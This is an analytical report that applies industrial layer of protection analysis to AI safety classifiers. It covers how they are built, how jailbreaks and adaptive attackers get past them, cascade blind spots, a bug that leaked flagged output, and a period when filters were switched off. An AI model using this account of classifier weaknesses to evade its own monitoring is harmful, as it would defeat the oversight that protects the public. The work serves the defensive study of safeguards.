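# Input and output safety classifiers as creditable layers in misuse risk accounting

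## Protection layers and how risk reduction is credited

Safety classifiers are machine-learning models that AI developers run beside a large language model to catch dangerous exchanges. An input classifier checks the user's prompt and an output classifier checks the answer. If either flags dangerous content, such as instructions for culturing a pathogen, the system withholds the answer. Developers use these classifiers to prevent misuse, meaning attempts to get help with weapons, cyberattacks or other serious harm. They also train the main model to refuse such requests, so a classifier is rarely the only safeguard.

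A developer deciding whether to release a model, and a regulator reviewing that decision, would both like a number for how much a safeguard reduces risk. That number is the safeguard's credit, the factor by which a risk account lowers the expected frequency of harm because the safeguard is present. For illustration, if an analyst expects one successful misuse in ten years without a classifier and one in a thousand years with it, the credit is 100.

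Chemical engineers have assigned risk reduction credits to valves, alarms and automatic shutdowns since the 1990s, and they have rules about which safeguards qualify. Plenty of equipment that makes a plant somewhat safer does not qualify.

### Origins of the method

A chemical plant usually has several defences against the same accident, such as the design of the process, the control system, operators who respond to alarms, relief valves, automatic shutdowns and blast walls. For a long time companies had no agreed way to decide how many were enough. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), teams settled the matter with subjective arguments and emotional appeals, and "occasionally simply by the loudness or persistence of an individual".

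Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) was the industry's answer. CCPS had suggested a rough version in 1993, several companies developed it independently, and after they compared notes at a conference in Atlanta in 1997, CCPS assembled a committee to write the method down. Part of the motive was economy. A full quantitative risk assessment of a plant is slow and expensive, and LOPA let engineers screen out the scenarios that did not need one. Its use later spread to fuel storage. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a task group from industry and government suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to decide how reliable protective systems had to be, as HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator.)

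Two international standards were developed over the same years. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in general. IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas, and paper. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of the main part of IEC 61511 without changes; IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later edition. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is optional under these standards. It appears in an informative annex of *EN 61511-3:2017* (2017), the European version of the guidance volume, alongside event trees and risk graphs.

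### The calculation

An analyst who carries out a LOPA takes one scenario at a time, with one cause and one consequence. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, sets out the order of work. The analyst first estimates how often the initiating event happens, meaning the fault or mistake that starts the sequence. Next comes a list of the safeguards that stand between that event and the harm, with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for each. A demand is an event that requires the safeguard to act, and the PFD is the chance that it does not do its job when the demand arrives. The analyst then multiplies:

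f = f_IE × PFD1 × PFD2 × … × PFDn

Here f_IE is the frequency of the initiating event, usually per year, and f is the frequency of the accident with the safeguards in place. A safeguard's credit is its risk reduction factor, which is the inverse of its PFD. For example, a safeguard that fails on one demand in a hundred has a PFD of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100.

Take a reactor in which the pressure climbs dangerously if the ordinary control system fails. Suppose this happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The figure is close to the best that the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 allows an analyst to assume for a control system built outside the standard: 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which over the 8,760 hours of a year comes to about 0.09. The reactor has a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01. It also has an automatic shutdown, again with a PFD of 0.01, that cuts off the feed when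 the pressure passes a limit. Then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

and the analyst expects the vessel to burst once in 100,000 years. The two safeguards together have earned a credit of 10,000.

Whether that is good enough depends on the accident frequency the company will tolerate. If its limit for an accident of this severity were one in a million years (again an illustrative figure, since companies set their own criteria), the estimated frequency would be ten times too high. The company would have to add a safeguard with a PFD of 0.1 or better, or improve an existing one. In *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, Jahanian (2025) says that when an automatic safety function is to provide the missing protection, the gap between the estimated and tolerable frequencies determines the PFD it must achieve.

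The inputs are less precise than their product suggests. The CCPS table of typical values, in a page that AIChE issued as a correction, gives a relief valve a PFD of 0.01 for screening purposes, but the range from literature and industry is 0.1 to 0.00001. That is a spread of four orders of magnitude for one of the most familiar devices in engineering, and according to the table, the valve's effectiveness also depends on the service it is in. Analysts can accept this uncertainty because they work in powers of ten and choose cautious values. This is a useful precedent for crediting an AI classifier, because mature practice has never required a PFD to two significant figures, only some reason to believe the power of ten.

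Analysts can also include conditional modifiers, which are probabilities that apply once dangerous material has been released, such as the probability that the vapour ignites or that somebody is nearby. The counterpart in misuse would be the probability that a person who has obtained a harmful answer can carry it out. That probability may be small, and it belongs in the account, but it should not add to the classifier's credit because it does not result from the classifier.

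### Safety instrumented functions and integrity levels

The automatic shutdown in the example is a safety instrumented function. Its sensor measures the pressure, its logic solver compares the reading with a limit, and its final element, here a valve, brings the plant to a safe state. This function is the plant equipment most similar to a misuse classifier, which also takes in a signal, applies a threshold and blocks something.

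IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 sort these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times more demanding than the one before it.

| Safety integrity level | PFD, demand mode | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
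| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shutdown with a PFD of exactly 0.01 is at the strong end of level 1. Level 4 is rare. Under the 2003 text, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, because this performance is hard to reach and harder to maintain over the life of a plant. A company that claims level 4 must either demonstrate the figure explicitly, by analysis and testing, or show both extensive operating experience with the components and enough data on their failures.

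An ordinary control system not built to the safety standards can be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, however well it has performed. An owner who wants to claim more has to design it to the standard. A safety integrity level therefore reflects how a device is specified, built, tested and maintained, as well as how often it has worked. Jahanian notes that a higher level involves stricter engineering, operating and maintenance practices along with better hardware.

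The table needs its last column because the PFD is suited to rare demands. When a shutdown has to act only once in several years, the accident rate is the demand rate times the PFD. When demands are frequent, a broken shutdown will face one almost immediately, so accidents happen about as often as breakdowns, and the useful measure is breakdowns per hour. The 2003 text puts the usual dividing line at one demand a year. A classifier on a popular AI service almost certainly faces misuse attempts far more often than that, so the PFD column can't be used directly to find its integrity level.

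### The tests for an independent protection layer

An analyst may include a safeguard in the LOPA product only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. AIChE's magazine article *LOPA* lists three criteria (effective, independent, auditable), while AIChE elsewhere names seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. The lists differ mostly in how finely they divide the same requirements, which four tests can cover.

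The safeguard must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence in question when it works as designed. A relief valve too small for the worst pressure surge fails this test even if it opens every time. So does a shutdown that acts too late, which is why the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires designers to specify how quickly the system must bring the process to a safe state.

To be credited, a safeguard must be independent of both the event that starts the scenario and every other safeguard in the product. Safeguards fail this criterion unnoticed more often than any other, because two devices can look separate and still share a weakness. The standard's example is a material that plugs both the relief valve and the pressure sensor.

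The next requirement is dependability, which means there must be grounds for the claimed PFD. IEC 61511 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from wear and corrosion, and across many similar parts they occur at a steady rate that engineers can measure. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or software, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions do, until someone changes the design. The standard acknowledges that systematic failures "cannot be statistically quantified". It requires disciplined design and review to control them, and uses failure-rate calculations mainly for hardware.

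Finally, the safeguard must be auditable, so that someone can inspect it, test it and check the records. Access security and management of change fit best under this requirement, because a PFD established last year is weak evidence of how reliable a device is after someone has bypassed or modified it.

According to the consultancy Primatech, the same safeguard may qualify as a protection layer in one scenario but not in another, and mistakes about qualification are common. For example, a relief valve protects a vessel against overpressure but does nothing about a leaking flange. Similarly, a classifier trained to recognise biological weapons work could earn credit in biological weapons scenarios but none in cyberattack scenarios.

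### Dependent safeguards

The chance that two safeguards both fail equals the product of their PFDs only if they are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. In the reactor example, suppose a single fault disables both the relief valve and the shutdown on one demand in a thousand. This fault accounts for only a tenth of each device's failures, and an engineer who tested each one alone might not notice it. But the chance that both fail is now at least 0.001 instead of 0.0001, so the vessel bursts at least ten times as often as the LOPA predicted.

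Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis where an analyst cannot disregard such dependencies. A fault tree links the accident, called the top event, through logical ANDs and ORs to the basic events that could cause it, such as a stuck valve, a blocked line or a power cut. If one blocked line can disable two safeguards, the analyst enters it once and connects it to both branches, so its probability counts only once. LOPA multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities, which in effect requires the line to block twice. Fault tree analysis requires specialist software and skill, and the analyst must also know what the shared causes are. These are harder to identify in a neural network than in pipework, which matters a good deal when a developer stacks one classifier on another and wants a separate credit for each.

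### Misuse as a demand

For a classifier, a demand is a misuse attempt that reaches it. The most worrying demands use jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who finds one can use it for a series of questions. Each study sets its own cut-off for what counts as universal.

Developers find these weaknesses mainly by inviting attacks. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to break a safeguard so that the developer learns of a flaw before a real attacker uses it. A bounty programme pays outsiders for successful attacks that they report.

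Classifiers also make false refusals, in which they block a legitimate request, such as a hospital pharmacist's question about a toxin. Similarly, safety systems in industrial plants sometimes trigger a shutdown when nothing is wrong. The standard classifies these shutdowns as safe failures because they do not directly endanger anyone, but it also requires designers to state a maximum rate for them.

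The analogy with the plant looks fairly close, but it is misleading in one respect, because jailbreakers adapt to the safeguard and reactor pressure does not. A jailbreaker studies the classifier, tries again after each refusal and can share whatever works, so the demands change in response to the protection. The resulting failures are systematic in the sense of IEC 61511, since they come from a gap in the classifier that stays open until someone retrains or redesigns it. A strict reading of the standard would therefore rule out a statistical PFD from the start. A defender of credits can reply that attackers differ in skill and patience, so some measurable share of their attempts will succeed, and that even a rough order-of-magnitude estimate would be better than letting the most persistent person win the argument. This reply works only if the measured share also holds for attackers nobody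 has tested and the classifier meets the other conditions for credit.

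## How input, output and exchange classifiers work

An early design from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how closely a misuse classifier resembles a safety instrumented function. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the design, which Anthropic has since revised. An input classifier first scores how likely the user's prompt is to seek restricted content. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses and the main model never answers. Otherwise the main model starts writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After every token, an output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as that estimate passes a threshold. By then the user may have seen the beginning of the answer.

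Classifiers often check more than the typed prompt. According to an Anthropic help page, those on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also check files, web search results, stored memory and anything else the model reads.

In industrial plant terms, the neural network that scores the text is the sensor, the comparison with the threshold is the logic, and the software that withholds or cuts off the answer is the final element, or actuator. The actuator fits the comparison best because it is ordinary software that engineers can test by sending it a known flag. It can also fail while the classifier works perfectly. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on that error.

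The comparison with a sensor is weaker. A pressure transmitter measures something that exists independently of the instrument, so a technician can check its reading against a gauge. A classifier estimates whether a text belongs to a category that people have defined, and the only way to check its estimate is to have a person or machine judge the same text. The attacker also writes much of the text being classified.

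The safe state also differs. A tripped reactor stays shut down until operators restart it, but after a refusal the same user can immediately send the AI service another prompt. A block ends only one exchange, so stopping the user's wider attempt requires another measure, such as an account ban.

### Training on written rules

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers, which means they trained an existing model further on examples of one task. A developer could also instruct a general-purpose language model to judge each exchange, and Anthropic tested classifiers of this kind early on. A fine-tuned model costs less to run, and engineers can correct a weakness by adding examples of it to the training data.

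The examples come from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, and the classifier needs these permitted categories to avoid blocking everything that sounds chemical.

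Anthropic then gives the constitution to a helpful-only model, a language model without the usual training to refuse. This model writes prompts for each category and both harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Software then augments the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them with known jailbreaking techniques, sometimes several at once. To add more examples through automated red-teaming, the helpful-only model receives descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns. Finally, the engineers mix in large pools of harmless text and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

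For someone who wants to credit the resulting classifier, the constitution serves as its specification. Systematic failures can begin there if the rules omit a dangerous activity or the generated examples represent a listed activity badly. A language model composed the attacks from known techniques, so good performance on them is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new technique.

Written rules make a classifier's intended coverage easy to inspect. Anthropic has published the four categories that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, are trained to distinguish: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as exploit development, low-risk dual uses, and benign uses. The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. As a deliberate safety margin, they also block a large fraction of the third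 and some of the fourth. Fraud without malware is outside their scope, so they receive no credit in scenarios of that kind.

The rules are also easy to change, and a credit may no longer be valid after a change. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that triggered on almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology interventions then fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but the August classifier triggers on a different set of requests from the June one, so a PFD measured in June does not apply to it.

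### Judging the answer together with the prompt

In the 2025 design, the output classifier had access only to the answer. Some harmful answers look innocent without the question that produced them, and the purpose of some prompts becomes clear only once the model has begun to respond. Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up innocent-looking harmful answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests in which two classes of attack still got past both classifiers.

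The attacks made the model's answers less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only slightly reassuring, because the wide difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone. As the main model writes, the classifier assesses each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far, reusing earlier computation to reduce the compute needed for the repeated checks. The engineers needed no new training method because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the growing exchange. Compute rose by half because a larger model now checked the output. Red-teamers found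 high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often per query as in the two-classifier system, but the comparison is based on 2 findings versus 13, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

The exchange classifier did better than the older system's two classifiers because each of those two lacked information that it needed. A careless LOPA might enter the older system as two protection layers and the exchange classifier as one, so an analyst who counted layers would have wrongly ranked the older system higher.

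### Cascades and activation probes

Assessing every exchange as it grows takes a lot of compute, and most exchanges are about ordinary topics such as recipes or spreadsheets. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a cascade, in which a small first-stage classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger second-stage classifier, which decides. Because a first-stage flag only escalates the exchange and doesn't refuse it, engineers can set the first threshold very low without annoying users. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

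This looks like two layers of protection, but the logic runs the other way. LOPA multiplies PFDs when either safeguard alone could prevent the accident. A cascade blocks only if both stages flag the exchange, so a miss by the first stage is final. Suppose, as an illustration, that the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 5% of those it receives. The cascade then misses

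1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069

or about 7%. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.1%, which is too optimistic by a factor of nearly 70. Plant engineers use the same arrangement, called two-out-of-two voting, when they want fewer spurious shutdowns and can accept a higher PFD in return.

The next saving came from replacing the first stage with an activation probe. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model uses to work out what comes next. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

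z = Wᵀψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations, W holds the weights, b is a constant and z is the resulting score. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 did better than probes that used fewer layers, and almost matched a separate classifier built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

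The final system combines the two. A probe monitors every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and when its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then calculates

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The scores are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Zero means even odds, and a positive number means harm is more likely than not. In an invented example, the probe gives 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −1 (27%), so the final score is 0.65 (about 66%). If the classifier gave −4 instead, the final score would be −0.7 (33%). A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score. For escalated exchanges, neither component has its own actuator, so a risk account should treat the combination as one safeguard with one PFD.

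Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which flagged about one in every hundred of those exchanges, or 0.05% of all traffic.

| System | Traffic reaching a second stage | Compute overhead (last generation = 100) |
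|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No second stage | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | No second stage | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

The 40-fold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues highlight is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is closer to 30-fold, and part of it comes from newer models and better software rather than from the cascade. Low compute use has some bearing on credit, because a PFD covers only the demands that reach a safeguard, and developers have less reason to exempt traffic from a classifier that needs very little compute.

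### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes similar components in a different order. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol, the most capable, then Terra and Luna.

For all three, a fast topical classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a safety reasoner, a language model that OpenAI trained to place an answer in a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks the answer if it falls in a high-risk category. Anthropic trains its first stage to detect harmful exchanges, whereas OpenAI trains its first stage to detect subject matter, which is probably easier to recognise. However, the safety reasoner must then assess the answer to every innocent question about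 bacteria or firewalls. The cascade arithmetic applies here too, since the reasoner cannot block a conversation that never reaches it.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activations during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or resumes the stream. A false alarm makes the user wait only briefly, so OpenAI can pause answers more readily than it could refuse them.

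Activation patterns differ between models, and OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. A PFD measured on Sol would therefore be weak evidence of the PFD on Terra, and even weaker evidence for Luna, which has no activation classifiers.

In the third part, automated systems search across conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. An account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then tighten blocking for that account, remove its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or ban it. These measures can stop a user's whole project, which blocking one answer cannot, but they take effect after some answers have already gone out. In September 2026 OpenAI described the same general layers (trained refusals, system-level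 classifiers and offline detection) in its account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship.

OpenAI reports that the real-time monitoring system catches 94.8% of harmful test examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity (its recall). If it caught the same shares of real misuse, it would reduce risk by factors of about 19 and 5. OpenAI made the test set difficult on purpose, using borderline production traffic, cases its investigators had found and synthetic examples. This mix doesn't match the requests the system faces in use, so the true factors could be higher, or much lower against attackers who adapt.

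### What happens when a classifier fires

A classifier only produces a score, and any risk reduction comes from what the system does with it. The designs above differ more in how they use the score than in how they detect misuse.

| Safeguard | Action | What a risk account could credit |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier (2025) | Blocks before any answer | Preventing the whole answer |
| Output classifier (2025) | Halts the answer | Preventing the rest of the answer |
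| Exchange classifier and probe system (2026) | Block or halt | As above, as one safeguard |
| First stage of a cascade | Escalates | Nothing separately |
| Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 classifiers for cybersecurity and biology | Route to a weaker model | The gap between the two models |
| GPT-5.6 activation classifiers | Pause, then block or resume | The block, if the second check confirms |
| GPT-5.6 safety reasoner | Blocks | Preventing the blocked answer |
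| Offline and account-level detection | Flag for later action | Later steps of an attempt, if someone acts |

Routing sends flagged requests to a less capable model, a safeguard with no close equivalent in a chemical plant. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, requests that its classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities to train a competitor) went to Claude Opus 4.8. The user still got an answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened, so routing removes only the extra help that the stronger model could have given. The credit could be large if a scenario depends on abilities that only Fable 5 has, but routing earns no credit if Opus 4.8 would be just as useful to the attacker.

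Anthropic reported that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. However, it ran that evaluation in a mode that blocked requests instead of routing them, and nobody in it tried to evade the safeguards. The result supports some credit for blocking unsophisticated requests. To credit routing, an analyst would also need to know how Opus 4.8 performed on the same tasks.

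The action can vary even when the classifier is the same. On Opus 5.5, cybersecurity flags trigger a switch to Opus 4.8, dual-use biology flags trigger a switch to Opus 5, and distillation flags block the request. If users turn automatic switching off, a flag pauses the conversation instead. Companies that use the Claude API have to set up the fallback themselves, and without it, a flagged request stops. After GPT-5.6 blocks a prompt, ChatGPT offers the user an easy way to retry it on a less capable model.

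Flagging alone is most like a plant alarm, which prevents harm only if somebody responds in time. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 standard to models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards plan for that standard includes classifiers that block in real time and more powerful offline classifiers that identify jailbreak attempts. The offline classifiers may well be better at detection, but they cannot withdraw an answer that the user has already read. Any credit for them has to come from what Anthropic does next, such as closing the account or retraining the real-time classifier.

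Safeguards also differ between users. Anthropic reduces blocking for qualifying security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program. It offers a small group of vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. A risk account needs a separate line for these users, with less credit or none for classifiers and whatever credit the vetting can justify.

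Sometimes a developer exempts people from its classifiers without knowing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's August risk report, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms its contractors used to rate and test models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers find suspicious exchanges later. When Anthropic eventually searched the transcripts, its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those they read. A risk account that credited blocking and offline review separately for those eleven months would have counted two safeguards, although one setting had disabled both.

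## What counts as a demand and what counts as a failure

A demand on a misuse classifier is an attempt at misuse, but one attempt could be a single prompt, a question that somebody rewords until it works, everything one person tries, or a project that several people share. A relief valve is simpler, because each dangerous rise in pressure is one demand and the valve either opens or stays shut. A classifier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is undefined until the analyst decides what counts as one attempt and which results count as failures.

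### Units of demand

The failure rate per query is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The rate per task is the share of harmful questions or jobs that an attacker eventually completes, however many prompts it takes. The rate per attacker is the share of attackers who get everything they need. A campaign is a whole project to cause harm, which may involve several people and accounts, and the rate per campaign is the share of projects that get the help they were missing. The campaign fits LOPA best because LOPA starts from an initiating event, which in misuse is somebody setting out to do harm, but the rate per query is the easiest to measure.

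These rates can differ widely, as they did in Anthropic's first bounty programme. Sharma and colleagues challenged participants to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by prototype classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They offered up to $15,000 and estimated that 183 people actively took part.

| Unit | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
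| Query | A prompt obtains at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer | 0.5% of a random sample of prompts |
| Harmful task | At least one report answers the question in half detail | 10 of 10 questions |
| Attacker | One person answers all ten questions in full detail | Nobody (the best answered 6) |
| Campaign | The participants, pooling their results, answer all ten in half detail | They would have succeeded |

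The same test can show that one prompt in 200 succeeded and that every question got a harmful answer at least once. Repeated attempts explain much of the difference. If each prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer after 139 prompts. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals, and fifty variations on a failed approach are less likely to succeed than fifty independent attempts.

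When Sharma and colleagues tested the sampled prompts on a helpful-only model, only about 16% produced a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the safeguards. By this measure, the other 84% would have been harmless without a classifier, so they were not really demands. Dividing 16% by the 0.5% therefore gives a risk reduction factor of 32, rather than the 200 implied by the inverse of 0.5%. Refusal training alone had already reduced the rate to about 14%, so the classifiers account for a factor of 28.

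OpenAI has also published a per-query rate. It wrote six new test tasks to prepare for models that could help create novel biological threats, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts red-teamers sent while attempting them. Readers cannot tell from this rate how many red-teamers finished a task.

### Random and systematic failure

A device can fail only in relation to a stated function. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes longer, it has failed, even though it closes.

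IEC 61508, like IEC 61511, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes. It treats every software failure as systematic, so all of a classifier's misjudgements are systematic too, even when they look random.

According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee included random failures in the probability calculation but excluded systematic ones because it thought engineers could fix a systematic fault permanently. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, accordingly describe the PFD bands of the safety integrity levels as measures for random hardware failures. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, still requires attention to both kinds of failure before a protection layer can be called dependable. If the calculation covers only random hardware failures, a classifier's servers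 could have an excellent PFD even if the classifier missed every harmful prompt.

IEC 61508 defines probability of failure on demand (PFD) as unavailability, meaning the chance that the device is not in a state to act when the demand comes. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that software which restarts cleanly between demands is always available, so its average unavailability is zero even if it handles some inputs wrongly. Anthropic's contractor exemption was a period of unavailability, because the classifiers were off. A risk account has to cover such periods as well as successful jailbreaks, in which the classifier is on but gives the wrong answer.

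Statistics can still be useful for software. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, but if the inputs arrive at random, so do the failures, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues. Lundteigen and Rausand accept the same reasoning where the triggering condition is random. Suppose that gaps in a classifier's training data cause it to miss one in fifty kinds of harmful request, and that the people sending requests know nothing about the gaps and send every kind equally often. They will hit a gap 2% of the time, so 2% is a valid PFD for them until they start looking for the gaps.

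### Attackers who look for the gaps

The case against using a PFD for adversaries can rest on four premises. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) raised most of them about computer systems in general and proposed a way around them.

The argument assumes that valves fail at random, which is only roughly true. Corrosion proceeds at the same rate whether or not a dangerous demand is coming, so last year's failures are a guide to next year's. But Lundteigen and Rausand note that the failure rates plant operators experience mix random failures with systematic ones that nobody has properly corrected, and that these rates are often higher than manufacturers suggest. Some of the PFDs engineers already use must therefore include systematic failures.

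The next premise is that attackers search for inputs that cause failures. Reliability engineers assume a fixed operational profile, meaning a stable set of probabilities for the inputs a system will meet. Littlewood and colleagues say that security never has one, because attackers give up on methods that don't work and invent others that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined. But the researchers were not sure how much this matters, since to the owner an invented attack looks much like an unanticipated natural event, and engineers readily use probability for such events.

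The critic then adds that a jailbreak works repeatedly once somebody has found it. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, one vulnerability can produce a cluster of breaches, and each breach after the first takes the attacker little effort. Recent evidence strongly supports this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI, which reported these results, had given the testers live feedback from the classifiers that no real attacker would have, so outsiders would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. Reusing one does not depend on that feedback in the same way.

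The last premise is that attackers can share what they find, including failed attempts. Littlewood and colleagues describe an attacker who has tried many of a system's possible passwords without success and can sell the list of wrong ones to someone else, who then needs less effort to get in. If all four premises hold, a failure rate from last month's testing may be a poor guide to how the system will fare against next month's attackers.

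Littlewood and colleagues proposed to measure security against the attacker's effort instead of against time. Let E be the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. Then

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the chance that the system resists an attack of effort e, in a stated threat environment. Effort here combines money, hours, experience and ability. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* calls it a rather complex variable and includes education in it, and Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, in *On measurement of operational security*, ran a pilot experiment to judge whether anyone could collect the necessary data. A PFD in this scheme is 1 − R(e) for one type of attacker and one level of effort. Analysts would then estimate separately how many such attackers there are and how hard they try.

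AI developers already produce parts of this curve. In one jailbreak evaluation, OpenAI reports the model's worst-case success in resisting attack at different attacker budgets, though it runs the test without the production classifiers. The bounty programme gives another point. Its participants worked for roughly 4,720 hours (with wide confidence bounds), or about 26 hours per active person, and none found a universal jailbreak by the programme's definition. This is useful evidence about skilled people working for a few days for a $15,000 reward, but much weaker evidence about a state laboratory.

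Conditioning on effort goes a long way towards meeting the point about searching, but sharing is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices each spend ten hours and have a 1% chance of success, while two experts each spend 500 hours and have a 50% chance. Suppose also that all 102 would succeed if there were no classifier. The expected number of successes with the classifier is

100 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

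so the credit is 51. Now let any expert who succeeds publish the method, and let every novice use it before the developer closes the gap. At least one expert succeeds 75% of the time, the expected number of successes rises to about 76, and the credit drops to 1.3. The separate PFDs for novices and experts were both correct. The account left out the event that connects them, and an analyst would need to estimate how often working jailbreaks become public and how long they stay open.

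Industrial security standards do not assign a probability. The IEC 62443 series covers the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. As IEC describes it, engineers divide a plant into zones, set a target security level for each according to threat and risk, and compare that target with the level the control system can achieve. The levels run from 1, which protects against casual or accidental violations, to 4, which protects against sophisticated attackers with extensive resources and high motivation. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* calls these definitions qualitative.

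A comparable grade for a classifier might read "resists novices who use published jailbreaks". That would be less misleading than a PFD that doesn't specify an attacker, but a grade can't be multiplied by a frequency, so it can't produce a credit in LOPA. It could still specify which attackers a measured PFD applies to.

### Harm that takes many steps

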